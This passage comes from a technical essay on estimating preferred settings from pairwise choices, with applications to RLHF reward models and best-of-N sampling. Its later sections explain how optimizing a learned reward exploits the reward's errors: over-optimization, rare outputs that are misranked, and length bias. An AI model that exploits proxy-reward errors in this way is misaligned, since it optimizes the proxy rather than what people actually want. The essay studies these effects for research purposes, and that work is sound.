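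The 80 wider pairs gave a standard error of the same size, 0.33. That is a looser standard than an 80 percent chance of detection, but the gap is still huge when the same standard is used. If the experimenter centres pairs on 5.83 and keeps their settings four steps apart, about 450 trials are enough to show that 5.83 is not the peak. The error of 0.33 makes almost no difference to the user when the settings are compared directly, but it shifts the log-odds by 0.26 in a wide pair.

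The direct comparison is so hard partly because a parabola is flat at the top. If utility instead fell in a straight line on each side, at a rate of 0.4 per step, the same error would make a difference of 0.13 in log-odds, and about 1,800 trials would be enough to detect it.

Wide pairs give a more precise estimate only under the assumption that utility falls equally fast on both sides of the peak. Suppose utility is rounded at the top but slightly lopsided, so that pairs four steps apart put the peak 0.4 too high. This error grows with the square of the separation, while the random error is inversely proportional to the separation. With 80 trials centred close to the peak and κ at 0.1, the typical total error is 0.57 for pairs two steps apart, 0.49 for four and 1.6 for eight. The best separation is about 3.2, with an error of 0.43. The best separation narrows slowly as trials are added,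 and halving it takes 64 times as many trials.

If the goal is only to set the lamp, an error the user can't notice hardly matters. A bias of a full step matters more, and the experimenter can check for one by comparing the final estimate with settings two or three steps away on each side.

### What adapting can save

If the user never makes a mistake, each answer shows which side of the pair's midpoint the peak is on. Locating the peak to within a third of a step on a dial from 0 to 10 means narrowing it down to one of 30 intervals. An experimenter who chooses all the pairs in advance needs 29 of them. One who chooses each pair after seeing the last answer can halve the remaining range every time, and needs only five. Doubling the precision increases these numbers to 59 and six.

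Massimino and Davenport prove a general version for an ideal point with n features that lies within a distance R of a known centre. Apart from logarithmic factors, about nR/ε randomly chosen comparisons are enough to locate the point to within ε. No fixed set of fewer than 2nR/(eε) comparisons can guarantee that precision, where e ≈ 2.718. Their adaptive scheme centres the options on the latest estimate and halves their spread after each stage, so the number of comparisons grows only as n log n × log₂(R/ε).

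These counts assume perfect answers. Even so, in simulations with three features, splitting a small number of comparisons across many stages made the estimates worse, because the early stages put the later comparisons in the wrong place. With more comparisons, the staged scheme gave far better estimates than a fixed plan.

With noisy answers, adapting saves a larger share of trials when the user is more consistent. Suppose the experimenter spreads trials evenly over seven midpoints from 2 to 8, with settings four steps apart, and the user's peak is at 5.5. If κ is 0.1, each trial gives on average 63 percent as much information as one centred on the peak. For a more consistent user, with κ at 0.46, it gives only 14 percent, because most of the answers are predictable. Adapting would have saved little in the last example, because its four midpoints were already close to the peak. About 67 perfectly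 centred trials would have been as informative as those 80.

### Choosing the pair expected to reduce uncertainty most

A Bayesian procedure can keep the whole posterior instead of discarding half the dial after one answer. It can then choose the pair that is likely to narrow the posterior most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits, which is one for even odds between two possibilities and zero for certainty.

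Kontsevich and Tyler introduced a procedure of this kind, called Psi, for measuring thresholds in 1999. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, describe how it works. Applied to pairs of lamp settings, the steps are:

1. For each possible pair, average the response model over the current posterior to get the probability of each answer.
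2. For each answer, compute the posterior that would follow and its entropy.
3. Average the two entropies, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
4. Show the pair with the lowest average, and use the posterior after the user's answer as the prior for the next trial.

Suppose the peak is equally likely to be 4 or 7, and κ is 0.1. If the experimenter shows 3 and 8, the user picks 8 with probability 0.82 if the peak is 7 and 0.18 if it is 4. Either answer makes one of the peaks 82% likely, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.69. If the experimenter shows 1 and 3, the user probably picks 3 in both cases, so the expected entropy falls only to 0.96. Psi would therefore select 3 and 8. Eleven whole-number settings give only 55 pairs, so a computer can check them all between trials.

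The procedure is greedy, meaning it looks only one trial ahead. Chopin and colleagues use this version because earlier work found that looking two trials ahead was no better. Choosing pairs adaptively doesn't invalidate the posterior, because each pair depends only on earlier answers, which the posterior already takes into account.

The original Psi method chooses pairs to reduce uncertainty about all the parameters, including those the experimenter doesn't care about. A pair centred on the peak gives no information about κ, because the user picks each setting half the time whatever κ is. To learn κ, Psi would therefore show pairs centred well away from the peak. A later version, psi-marginal, sums the posterior over nuisance parameters such as κ before computing the entropy, so it chooses pairs for what they reveal about the parameter of interest.

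An experimenter shouldn't centre every pair on the estimated peak, though, because a user with a precise peak would then choose each setting about half the time, just as a user with no preference would. Keeping perhaps a quarter of the trials for midpoints two or three steps away on each side helps distinguish the two cases and improves the estimate of κ.

### Simpler rules for choosing pairs

Computing every possible posterior becomes slow with several features and thousands of options. Canal and colleagues calculate the same expected gain as the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy the answer would have if the experimenter knew the peak. For 3 and 8 in the example, this is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits, the same as before. This formula needs only one batch of samples from the current posterior, however many pairs the experimenter considers.

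A pair whose answer is hard to predict can still reveal little about the peak. The choice between 5 and 5.01 is almost perfectly unpredictable, but it would be just as unpredictable if the experimenter knew the peak, so the expected information gain is nearly zero.

Canal and colleagues' equiprobable, maximum-variance rule combines these two considerations. It looks for pairs whose predicted answer is close to 50:50 and whose dividing line cuts across the direction in which the posterior is widest. On a single dial, the rule chooses the pair with the highest value of

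2kds − w|p̂ − 1/2|

where s is the posterior's standard deviation, p̂ is the predicted probability of one of the answers, and w sets the penalty for a predictable answer. The factor k is the pair's reliability. For each kind of noise, the first term favours the same separations as the table, so this rule also depends on an assumption about noise.

A second rule chooses the pair whose midpoint is closest to the posterior mean, so the experimenter doesn't have to calculate p̂ for every pair. For the lamp, this can be done by hand. If the current estimate is 5.3, the next pair is 3.3 and 7.3, shown in random order. Fixing the separation at four steps also keeps the estimate from depending on the noise model.

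Canal and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any way of choosing pairs. A single answer to a two-way choice can provide at most one bit. If the ideal point has D features, each ranging over one unit, then after n answers the average squared error is at least

D × 2^(−2n/D) / (2πe)

Canal and colleagues state this limit for two or more features. For a single dial from 0 to 10, the same argument gives a typical error of at least 2.4/2ⁿ steps after n answers, so no procedure could reach 0.33 with fewer than three answers. Real answers provide much less than one bit each. Once the posterior's standard deviation is 0.33, an answer about a pair four steps apart provides about 0.013 bits if κ is 0.1. This is why the example needed dozens of trials, and why the limit is of little use for planning a session with a noisy user. They also derive an upper limit on the expected number of questions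 under the equiprobable rule. Its noise term is roughly inversely proportional to the target variance, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers.

In their simulations on the map of 10,000 foods, averaged over 50 runs, both rules did about as well as maximising the expected gain directly, and clearly better than choosing pairs at random. But random pairs with a Bayesian estimate did better than two older adaptive methods that ignored noise when choosing pairs, including Massimino and Davenport's staged scheme. An experimenter with limited time should therefore get the response model and posterior right before refining how pairs are selected.

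### Constructing new pairs

With a fixed collection of foods or essays, a procedure has to search for a good pair from it. A lamp can produce any setting, so the experimenter can calculate the best pair and show it. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that centers the pair on the posterior mean, aligns it with the direction of greatest uncertainty, and then searches for the best separation.

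They argue that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they have too little in common. Their response model represents this by giving each option an error proportional to its squared distance from the peak. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the two options from the peak, the probability of choosing the first is

F( (r₂² − r₁²) / (σ₀√(r₁⁴ + r₂⁴)) )

where σ₀ is the amount of noise. If the midpoint misses the peak by one step, the easiest choice on a single dial is between settings two steps apart, one of which is exactly at the peak. The best pairs are therefore moderately far apart at first and get closer together as the posterior narrows.

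For a dial, this model implausibly removes the difficulty of comparing settings near the peak. Only the ratio of the two settings' distances from the peak matters, so a user whose peak is 6 would find the choice between 6 and 6.01 as easy as the choice between 6 and 9. To use the model for a lamp, an experimenter would have to add a minimum amount of noise that doesn't shrink with distance.

Nadagouda and colleagues compared their method with another method of constructing pairs in simulations with four features. Theirs performed equally well when noise was very low and better when noise was higher, though they acknowledge that the other method wasn't designed for their response model. For one randomly chosen user in a collection of Reddit summaries, a version that picks from existing pairs predicted preferences about as well as a search that scored every pair, and it chose its pairs much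 faster. The method also gave the lowest tracking error when used to tune a simulated robot's controller. These results support constructing pairs where possible, but they don't establish that people's errors follow the formula.

### Methods that assume no particular shape

All of these rules assume that utility has one peak and falls off in a known way. A Gaussian process requires only that utility be smooth. It is a probability distribution over possible utility curves, and each answer makes some curves more probable and others less. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process to search for the best option when the only data are pairwise choices.

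The model predicts the result of every possible pair, then scores each option by its average probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the whole range. The report calls the option with the highest score the win-total winner. If every option has a fixed utility and the noise is the same for all pairs, this is also the majority winner. Otherwise the two can differ. For a lamp user whose preferred setting varies around 6 with a spread of 2, the win-total winner is about 5.9, because more settings lie below 6 than above it.

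The most successful of González and colleagues' selection rules draws one curve at random from the posterior and chooses the option with the highest win total on that curve as the first of the pair. Early in the search the draws differ a lot, so the rule explores, and later they concentrate on the best region. The rule then picks the opponent for which the model is least sure of the probability of winning. If it instead picked the opponent with the least predictable result, it could forever repeat a contest already known to be even.

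They tested the method on four standard mathematical functions, one with a single input and three with two, using 200 simulated choices, and it consistently did best. On one function they also ran a method that treats each point on a grid as unrelated to its neighbours. It needed thousands of choices to approach the solution that the Gaussian process reached in 200. The Gaussian process evidently needs far fewer choices because it assumes the function is smooth.

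Assuming a single peak can save more comparisons. Without symmetry, a choice between 2 and 9 shows which setting the lamp's user prefers but reveals little about 5 or 6. The procedure has to compare settings near the peak, where each answer provides very little information. In *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021), Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, who work on hearing aids, cite earlier research in which a model with an explicit peak could outperform Gaussian processes. Their own model also has an explicit peak, with a sensitivity for each control.

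In this model, utility on a single dial falls linearly and at the same rate on each side of the peak. If a pair straddles the peak, the difference in utility depends only on how far the pair's midpoint is from the peak, as under normalized noise. If both settings are on the same side, the difference depends only on their separation, so the answer shows which side the peak is on but not how far away it is. Under this model, the experimenter should make pairs wide enough to straddle the peak but gains nothing from making them wider.

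Ignatenko and colleagues always include the winner of the previous comparison in the next one. This is convenient for the user, who keeps hearing the best sound so far, but it may be inefficient. If utility is a parabola with κ = 0.1 and the previous winner is exactly at the peak, no pair that includes it gives more than 0.09 units of information. A pair four steps apart and centred on the peak gives 0.16.

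### When each option is expensive to make

Reusing an option makes more sense when options take time to produce. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) considers a machine that makes plant-based meat. Each change of settings takes five to ten minutes to affect the product, and the operator has to judge it while it is warm. The method therefore compares each new sample with the one just before it.

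It also lets the operator answer that there is no difference. The model assumes the operator gives this answer when the perceived difference in utility is below a threshold, called the just-noticeable difference, which it estimates from the data. If two options are equally good and the threshold is about 0.6 times the spread of the noise in their difference, the three-way answer carries 27 percent more information about that difference than a forced choice. With a much larger threshold it carries less, because the operator says "no difference" too often.

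Erarslan and colleagues simulated 30 rounds on seven test functions, where the simulated user answered "no difference" to 10 to 34 percent of random pairs. Their method had the lowest average loss in utility on all seven. On one function, the loss was 0.020, compared with 0.034 for EUBO, a rival method, and 0.031 for their own method with the threshold fixed at zero. When the simulated user always had a definite preference, EUBO did better. Including the threshold in the model but ignoring it when selecting options gave worse results on the three functions they checked.

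Three operators then used the method to choose a temperature, water feed rate and screw speed. After 30 rounds, all three were satisfied with the recommended product. Each also tried between one and four alternatives by hand and preferred none of them. This shows the method is practical, but the study had no comparison group. The design is also open to order bias, because the new sample always comes second and the model has no term for that bias.

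### When the procedure assumes the wrong curve

An adaptive procedure uses its model to decide what to show, so a wrong model can affect the data as well as the analysis. Chopin and colleagues simulated this problem, but for estimating thresholds rather than peaks.

Chopin and colleagues tested six procedures for estimating a threshold, including Psi, psi-marginal and a non-adaptive method, with 60 to 120 trials. The task was to judge which of two patterns was closer, using the differences between the images in the two eyes. The threshold was the smallest difference at which an observer answered correctly 75 percent of the time. Very large differences are also hard to use, so some observers' success rates rise and then fall as the difference grows. When the procedures assumed that success rates only rise, all six had median biases above 4,000 percent for these observers, and extra trials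 barely helped.

The percentage is so large partly because many true thresholds were small. Chopin and colleagues capped estimates at 1,300 seconds of arc, the level they treated as stereoblindness. An estimate of 1,300 for a true threshold of 20 is a bias of 6,400 percent. When the same procedures allowed for a fall in the curve, every median bias was below 5 percent. Psi-marginal and a variant of it were the most precise, and Psi needed about twice as many trials to match them. With 120 trials, allowing for a fall made these two no worse when the curve only rose.

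The lamp's experimenter avoids this problem by varying the midpoint of the two settings while keeping their separation fixed. The problem remains if every setting is compared with the same reference, because an adaptive procedure that expects only a rise could follow the wrong side of the curve. Chopin and colleagues suggest finding a peak with an inward-outward staircase, which García-Pérez described in 2014, but they left it out of their simulations and tested no other procedure for that purpose.

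They also simulated people who answered at random, and counted how often each procedure still gave a measurable threshold. With the more flexible curve, the non-adaptive method gave one more than half the time and Psi more than a fifth of the time. For psi-marginal, the rate was about 4 percent after 60 trials and 0.15 percent after 120. A flexible model can fit random answers more easily, so an experimenter who allows for more curve shapes should also plan more trials.

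## Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons

An AI developer with the lamp user's 80 choices would probably fit a reward model to them and then train the system to produce whatever scores highest, rather than compute a posterior for the peak. The data and often the link function are the same, but the estimated peak now depends on which reward curves the developer allows.

### The two losses

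To fit a reward model, the developer adjusts the reward r to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the observed choices a lower probability. The Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −Σ log( 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) )

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The Thurstonian version, also called probit, replaces the logistic curve with the normal one:

loss = −Σ log Φ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

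Minimising either loss maximises the likelihood under its link. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive both as random utility models in which the noise is each annotator's personal bias.

Fitting the same choices with the Thurstonian loss gives rewards about 1.7 times smaller than with the Bradley–Terry loss. The Thurstonian loss also penalises surprising answers more heavily. If a user picks an option that the Bradley–Terry model scores 6 units below the other, that answer adds 6.0 to the Bradley–Terry loss and about 8.5 to the Thurstonian loss.

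The choice of link hardly changes the estimate when the midpoints fall on both sides of the peak, even if the counts are less regular than the lamp user's. Suppose another user sees the same four pairs and picks the upper setting 18, 15, 12 and 8 times out of 20 each. A quadratic reward fitted to these counts peaks at 6.48 under both losses, to two decimal places.

### Four shapes for the reward

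The most flexible reward gives each level its own score. For the lamp, such a reward can't identify the best tested level, because the four pairs (2 and 6, 3 and 7, 4 and 8, 5 and 9) have no level in common. The fit scores 6 above 2 and 5 above 9, each by 1.10. But adding the same number to the scores of 2 and 6 leaves the loss unchanged, so the choices don't show whether 6 is better than 5. A small penalty on large scores, which developers often add, would make 5 and 6 tie for the highest score, but the tie would come from the penalty. Connecting eight levels takes at least seven different pairs. With enough linked comparisons, the fit finds the best of the tested levels, but it still gives no score to untested levels such as 5.5.

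Sun and colleagues point out that reward models for language have the same problem on a larger scale. Free scores work well for a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. But in a typical reward-modelling data set, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the developer has to predict its score from features of the answer, as a formula in x does for the lamp.

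The simplest formula is linear, r(x) = wx. It predicts the same percentage of upper choices for every pair with the same separation. The lamp's user picked the upper setting in 40 of 80 trials, so the best-fitting slope is zero and the model predicts indifference for every pair. A linear reward with any other slope has its optimum at an end of the range, so the best setting would be 10 if the user had picked the upper setting 41 times and 0 if they had picked it 39 times.

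A quadratic reward is the ideal-point model again, with its peak at 5.5. A neural network can approximate any of these shapes and many others, so its peak can be anywhere, including at a level that no pair contained. The two levels in every pair of the session are four steps apart. Adding a wave that repeats every four steps to the quadratic reward therefore changes both rewards in each pair by the same amount, so every prediction stays the same. A wave that swings between −1 and 1, with crests at 3 and 7, moves the peak from 5.5 to 6.9. More trials of the same pairs would not distinguish the two rewards, but pairs with levels three steps apart would.

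The table compares these rewards on the user's 80 choices. It also includes a reward that is linear on each side of its peak and falls three times as fast above the peak as below it.

| Reward | Average loss per choice | Highest point |
|---|---|---|
| Free score per level | 0.618 | Not determined |
| Linear | 0.693 | None, because the line is flat |
| Quadratic | 0.618 | 5.5 |
| Straight slopes, steeper above the peak | 0.620 | 6.6 |
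| Quadratic plus a wave | 0.618 | 6.9 |

A coin toss would give an average loss of 0.693. The other four rewards fit almost equally well, and 80 choices are too few to distinguish them. The mirror image of the lopsided reward, which is steeper below the peak, fits as well as the original and peaks at 4.4. Changing the shape of the reward can therefore move the estimated peak by more than two steps, while changing the link hardly moves it.

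Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the option people chose, but accuracy is a poor guide to where the peak is. For the user with counts of 18, 15, 12 and 8, the linear reward always scores the upper setting higher and is right in 66 percent of trials, compared with 71 percent for the quadratic reward. Yet the linear reward is highest at a setting of 10 and the quadratic at 6.5, and according to the quadratic fit, this user would pick 6.5 over 10 in 78 percent of trials.

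Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss converges to the true reward, up to an added constant, if the reward is smooth and there are enough comparisons across the space of features. The number needed can be enormous. For a moderately smooth reward with d features and n comparisons, their bound on the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks as n^(−2/(2+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. A thousand times as many comparisons would divide the bound by 100 if there were one feature, but would reduce it by little more than 1 percent if there were 1,000. This is a worst case, and real rewards may depend on far fewer features than the network receives. Even so, a developer can't assume that a flexible network has found the right peak just because the data set is large.

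### Ideal points inside a neural network

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, build the ideal point into the network, so that the reward has a peak by design. A large pretrained model first turns each output and its prompt into a long list of numbers. A smaller network f, which the developer trains on the comparisons, then maps that list to a point in a new space. In the version called PAL-A, the reward for user i is

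−‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is the user's ideal point. Chen and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, so in their notation a lower number is better. With a logistic link, this is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores come from distances, just like the quadratic reward for the lamp.

PAL-A also learns the scale on which people judge distance. For the lamp, training f stretches some parts of the dial and compresses others, which can make a lopsided utility symmetric. It also brings back the ambiguity in the table, because several ways of stretching the dial fit the data from one user at one separation. To address this, PAL-A assumes that everyone shares the same f, so many people's choices help to determine it.

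The model also limits where a person's ideal point can be. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. If the prototypes for the lamp were 3 and 9, a user with equal weights would have a peak at 6, but the model couldn't represent a user whose peak is 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for people outside the range of the prototypes. To add a new user, the developer keeps f and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. Chen and colleagues prove that once there are enough other users, the number of comparisons needed per user grows with K instead of with the number of features.

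A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal depend on the prompt and compares directions in the new space instead of distances. Chen and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with simulated users who chose by length. For users in the training data, it predicted 92.8 percent of choices, compared with 91.1 percent for the best competing method. For new users, with ten comparisons each, it predicted 91.6 percent, while the competing methods predicted about 55 percent. This is good evidence that a few comparisons are enough to place a new user among known types. But most of the simulated users always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one, so the test included no user whose ideal length was between the extremes.

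The advantage is smaller or absent on choices that people made themselves. On one set of image comparisons, PAL-B scored 71.1 percent and PickScore, an established reward model, scored 71.9 percent, though PAL-B trained only 6.3 million parameters instead of almost a billion. On newer pairs that neither model was trained on, PAL-B scored 70.0 percent and PickScore 68.0 percent. In an earlier paper, also called *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) used the summary workers' own preferences and reached about 59 to 60 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for a much larger model. They suspect that strict instructions to labellers had removed most of the differences between people.

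The most direct evidence about peaks comes from simulations in which Chen and colleagues knew the ideal points. PAL-A recovered those points, but the simulated people followed the distance rule and the true f was linear.

### When the order of the outputs is enough

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several outputs doesn't need the exact rewards. In best-of-N sampling, a system produces N outputs for the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. For example, a parabola and an evenly sloped tent with the same peak give the highest score to the same lamp setting in any list.

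Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency. A learned reward is order-consistent if it gives the higher score to the truly better of any two outputs. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this requirement, so the developer doesn't need accurate choice probabilities. Sun and colleagues show that if annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger, a model that matches their choices often enough must also rank most pairs correctly.

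This led them to an even simpler method, which ignores the pairing. A standard classifier looks at each output separately and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds serve as the reward. The lamp's user chose 2 and 9 in 25 percent of the trials in which each appeared, 3 and 8 in 40 percent, 4 and 7 in 60 percent, and 5 and 6 in 75 percent. A smooth curve through these percentages peaks at 5.5, the same answer as before.

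The method works here because the opponents happen to be balanced. Suppose the experimenter adds 20 trials of 0 against 1. If κ is 0.1, the user picks 1 in about 73 percent of them, so the classifier scores 1 almost as highly as 5 or 6, although 1 has only beaten 0, the setting at which the lamp is off. Sun and colleagues interpret the score as the chance of winning against a randomly chosen opponent, so it is reliable only if the developer chooses opponents at random or in a balanced way.

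In their experiments, a separate reward model replaced the annotators, and each system returned the best of 500 outputs. The classifiers usually led to better outputs than Bradley–Terry, which did better only when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' advantage may depend on the networks and data used, because the argument about order gives no reason to prefer either method.

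### Why a penalty for change needs more than the order

Developers often train a system towards a higher reward instead of picking from its outputs. To stop it changing too much, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A policy is the distribution of outputs that a system produces, and the reference is usually the policy before this training. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Kallus gives the form of the best policy for this divergence:

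new probability of x ∝ reference probability of x × e^(r(x)/β)

Suppose an automatic controller sets the lamp, and before training its settings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. If the reward is quadratic, the trained settings are also normal, with mean

(μ/v + 2κx*/β) / (1/v + 2κ/β)

The trained mean is a weighted average of the reference mean and the peak. With a reference mean of 3, a variance of 1, a peak at 5.5 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained mean is (3 + 11)/3 = 4.67 if κ is 0.1 and (3 + 22)/5 = 5.0 if κ is 0.2. Both rewards have the same peak and rank the settings in the same order, but the steeper one moves the controller closer to the peak.

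The choice of link therefore affects the trained mean, even though it doesn't move the peak. If the developer replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a Thurstonian one and keeps the penalty weight at 0.1, the rewards shrink by a factor of 1.7 and the trained mean falls from 4.67 to 4.35. Ignoring lapses also lowers the trained mean, but by less. For the 80 choices, assuming a lapse rate of 10 percent would raise the mean from 4.63 to 4.70.

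### Training with an unknown link

Kallus avoids the problem of scale by setting a limit on the divergence instead of a penalty weight. In the example with κ at 0.1, the trained policy has a divergence of 1.6 from the reference. If the developer sets the limit at 1.6, doubling every reward also doubles the penalty weight needed to stay within it, so the trained mean is 4.67 for either value of κ.

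The shape of the reward can still affect the trained mean under a fixed limit, though the effect is small here. With the same limit of 1.6, an evenly sloped tent that peaks at 5.5 gives a trained mean of 4.71.

Fixing the divergence lets the experimenter train a policy without knowing the link. If the link is unknown, choice percentages show only which reward differences are larger than others. Comparing three outputs a, b and c with each other adds information, because the reward difference between a and c must equal the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c. Kallus proves that with enough varied trios, the only rewards consistent with these sums are the true ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt. Neither the multiplier nor the constant affects the policy when the divergence is fixed. The lamp's four pairs contain no such trio, so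 the experimenter would need to add pairs that share levels. The result also requires the same noise for every pair, so it doesn't cover a user whose choices become less reliable as the settings get further apart.

Kallus compared several methods with direct preference optimization (DPO) on simulated choices, with ten possible outputs and 1,000 comparisons per run. DPO is a common method that trains a policy on the choices without a separate reward model and assumes a logistic link. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. Kallus then made the link a mixture of two logistic curves and moved them apart, so that choices between outputs of similar value became less informative. DPO's average reward fell as the curves separated, while a method that estimated the link from the data did best throughout. The simulation shows that assuming the wrong link can harm a policy, but Kallus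 deliberately made the mixture very different from the logistic curve, much more so than a normal link would be.

### What maximising a fitted reward does to its errors

The penalty for change exists because a fitted reward is wrong in places, and maximising it moves the system towards outputs whose scores are too high. One cause of these errors is extrapolation. The earlier user with a peak at 8 compared only 2 with 4 and 4 with 6. A quadratic reward extends the slowing rise in utility to the correct peak. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, which continue in a straight line beyond their last bend. If the reward keeps rising at the rate it had between 4 and 6, where it gained 1.2, it is 2.4 higher at 10 than at 6. But the user likes 6 and 10 equally, because both are 2 away from the peak.

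Errors also matter within the range of the data, because selecting the highest score favours options that the model overestimates. If 100 outputs vary in true reward with a standard deviation of 1, and the fitted reward adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring output will on average score 3.5 units above a typical one, but its true reward will be only 1.8 units higher. Selection still helps in this case, and drawing more outputs would help further.

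True reward can fall if the reward model's largest errors are in rare outputs. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical outputs differently from the true reward. They prove that if this error is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate (how often the selected output beats a typical one). But a small error doesn't guarantee a high average reward, and they show that a large N can still make the results worse.

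For example, suppose a controller produces setting 10 in one percent of its outputs. Setting 10 is the user's worst, but the reward model ranks it highest and ranks all the other settings correctly. The model misranks only 2 percent of random pairs. If the controller returns the highest-scoring of 10 outputs, it returns setting 10 about 10 percent of the time. With 100 outputs, this rises to 63 percent. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises outputs which are unlikely under the original system, and they prove that its win rate doesn't decline as the number of outputs grows.

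In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this over-optimization develops. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As the system moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect.

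Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a rule. In their theory, the true rewards of the possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a divergence limit of K, and a share p of all outputs is suitable for any given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

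σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first part of the proof shows that a policy close to the reference can't concentrate much on the best outputs, which gives the limit from K. The second part uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about outputs that weren't compared, so the gain can't exceed that of picking the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy whose gain is within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy Bradley–Terry choices.

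If every output is suitable and K is large, 80 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.2σ, and 8,000 allow 4.4σ. A hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 38 percent. The formula also suggests that the divergence limit, which sets how far to train, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a lower limit leaves information unused and a higher one risks over-optimization.

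These limits don't apply to the lamp, because the theory assumes that comparing two outputs gives no information about any others. On a dial with a single smooth peak, a choice between 4 and 7 also gives information about 6. The assumption is more reasonable for a large collection of unrelated answers, although a reward model is useful because it can generalise from one answer to another.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and, for each reward model, recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N could reach on new prompts. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better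 than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The data therefore support very slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the larger data sets covered more prompts, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer collects more comparisons for the same prompts.

### The length of an answer

The length of a written answer varies continuously, like the lamp's dial, and reward models often misjudge it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on conversations with an AI assistant. People had chosen the longer answer in 58 percent of the test pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model scored the chosen answer higher in 81 percent of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57 percent where it was shorter. The model had apparently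 learned to use length as a sign of a better answer.

A common correction for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). This assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. Its predictions rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

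This bend makes a linear penalty a poor correction. Suppose the reward rises by a fixed amount per token up to 100 tokens and is flat after that. A per-token penalty below that amount puts the best length at exactly 100 tokens, whatever readers prefer, and a penalty above it puts the best length at zero. If the reward is already a parabola with its peak in the right place, a penalty of c per unit of length moves the peak down by c/(2κ).

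Zhao and colleagues' method alternates between two steps. In one, the small network learns the curve relating reward to length. In the other, the reward model learns from the human choices, while a second term in its loss discourages correlation with that curve. The reward model matched the human choice in 74 percent of test pairs where people chose the longer answer and 66 percent where they chose the shorter one, a narrower gap than before. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.8 percent.

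When each reward model picked the best of eight answers, the correction reduced the average length from 148 to 125 tokens. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with the original system's, and the correction raised the length-adjusted win rate from 68 to 73 percent. When the reward models labeled data for DPO, the correction reduced the average length from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the adjusted win rate from 59 to 62 percent. The correction therefore made answers shorter without lowering their quality in GPT-4's judgment, but these results don't show that readers like the new length best.

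Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may really prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. The fitted curve can't separate a preference for length from a preference for what longer answers contain, because the answers in each pair differ in both. Removing all correlation with length could also remove a real peak. If readers prefer answers of about 200 words to shorter or longer ones, a reward model unrelated to length can't represent that preference.

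To estimate the preferred length, a developer has to vary length as the experimenter varies the lamp, while keeping the main content the same. For example, readers could compare versions of the same answer with 50 and 100 words, 100 and 200, 200 and 400, and 400 and 800. The longer version in each pair has twice as many words, so the two lengths are always the same distance apart on a logarithmic scale. If readers prefer the longer version in the first two pairs and the shorter one in the last two, a reward that is quadratic in the logarithm of length will peak between the midpoints of the two middle pairs on that scale, which are roughly 140 and 280 words.

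## Pooling comparisons across people, prompts and uncertain outcomes

Readers differ in how long they want an answer to be. If a developer pools their choices, the estimated best length may suit few of them, and it may depend on which lengths they compared. Similar problems arise when a system has to treat different prompts alike, or when its actions have uncertain results.

### Two groups and one lamp

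Suppose an office shares one lamp. The ideal setting is 2 for 55 percent of the staff and 5.5 for the other 45 percent, and everyone always chooses the setting closer to their ideal. An experimenter shows the staff each pair of settings from 2, 5 and 7 equally often and records their choices without names.

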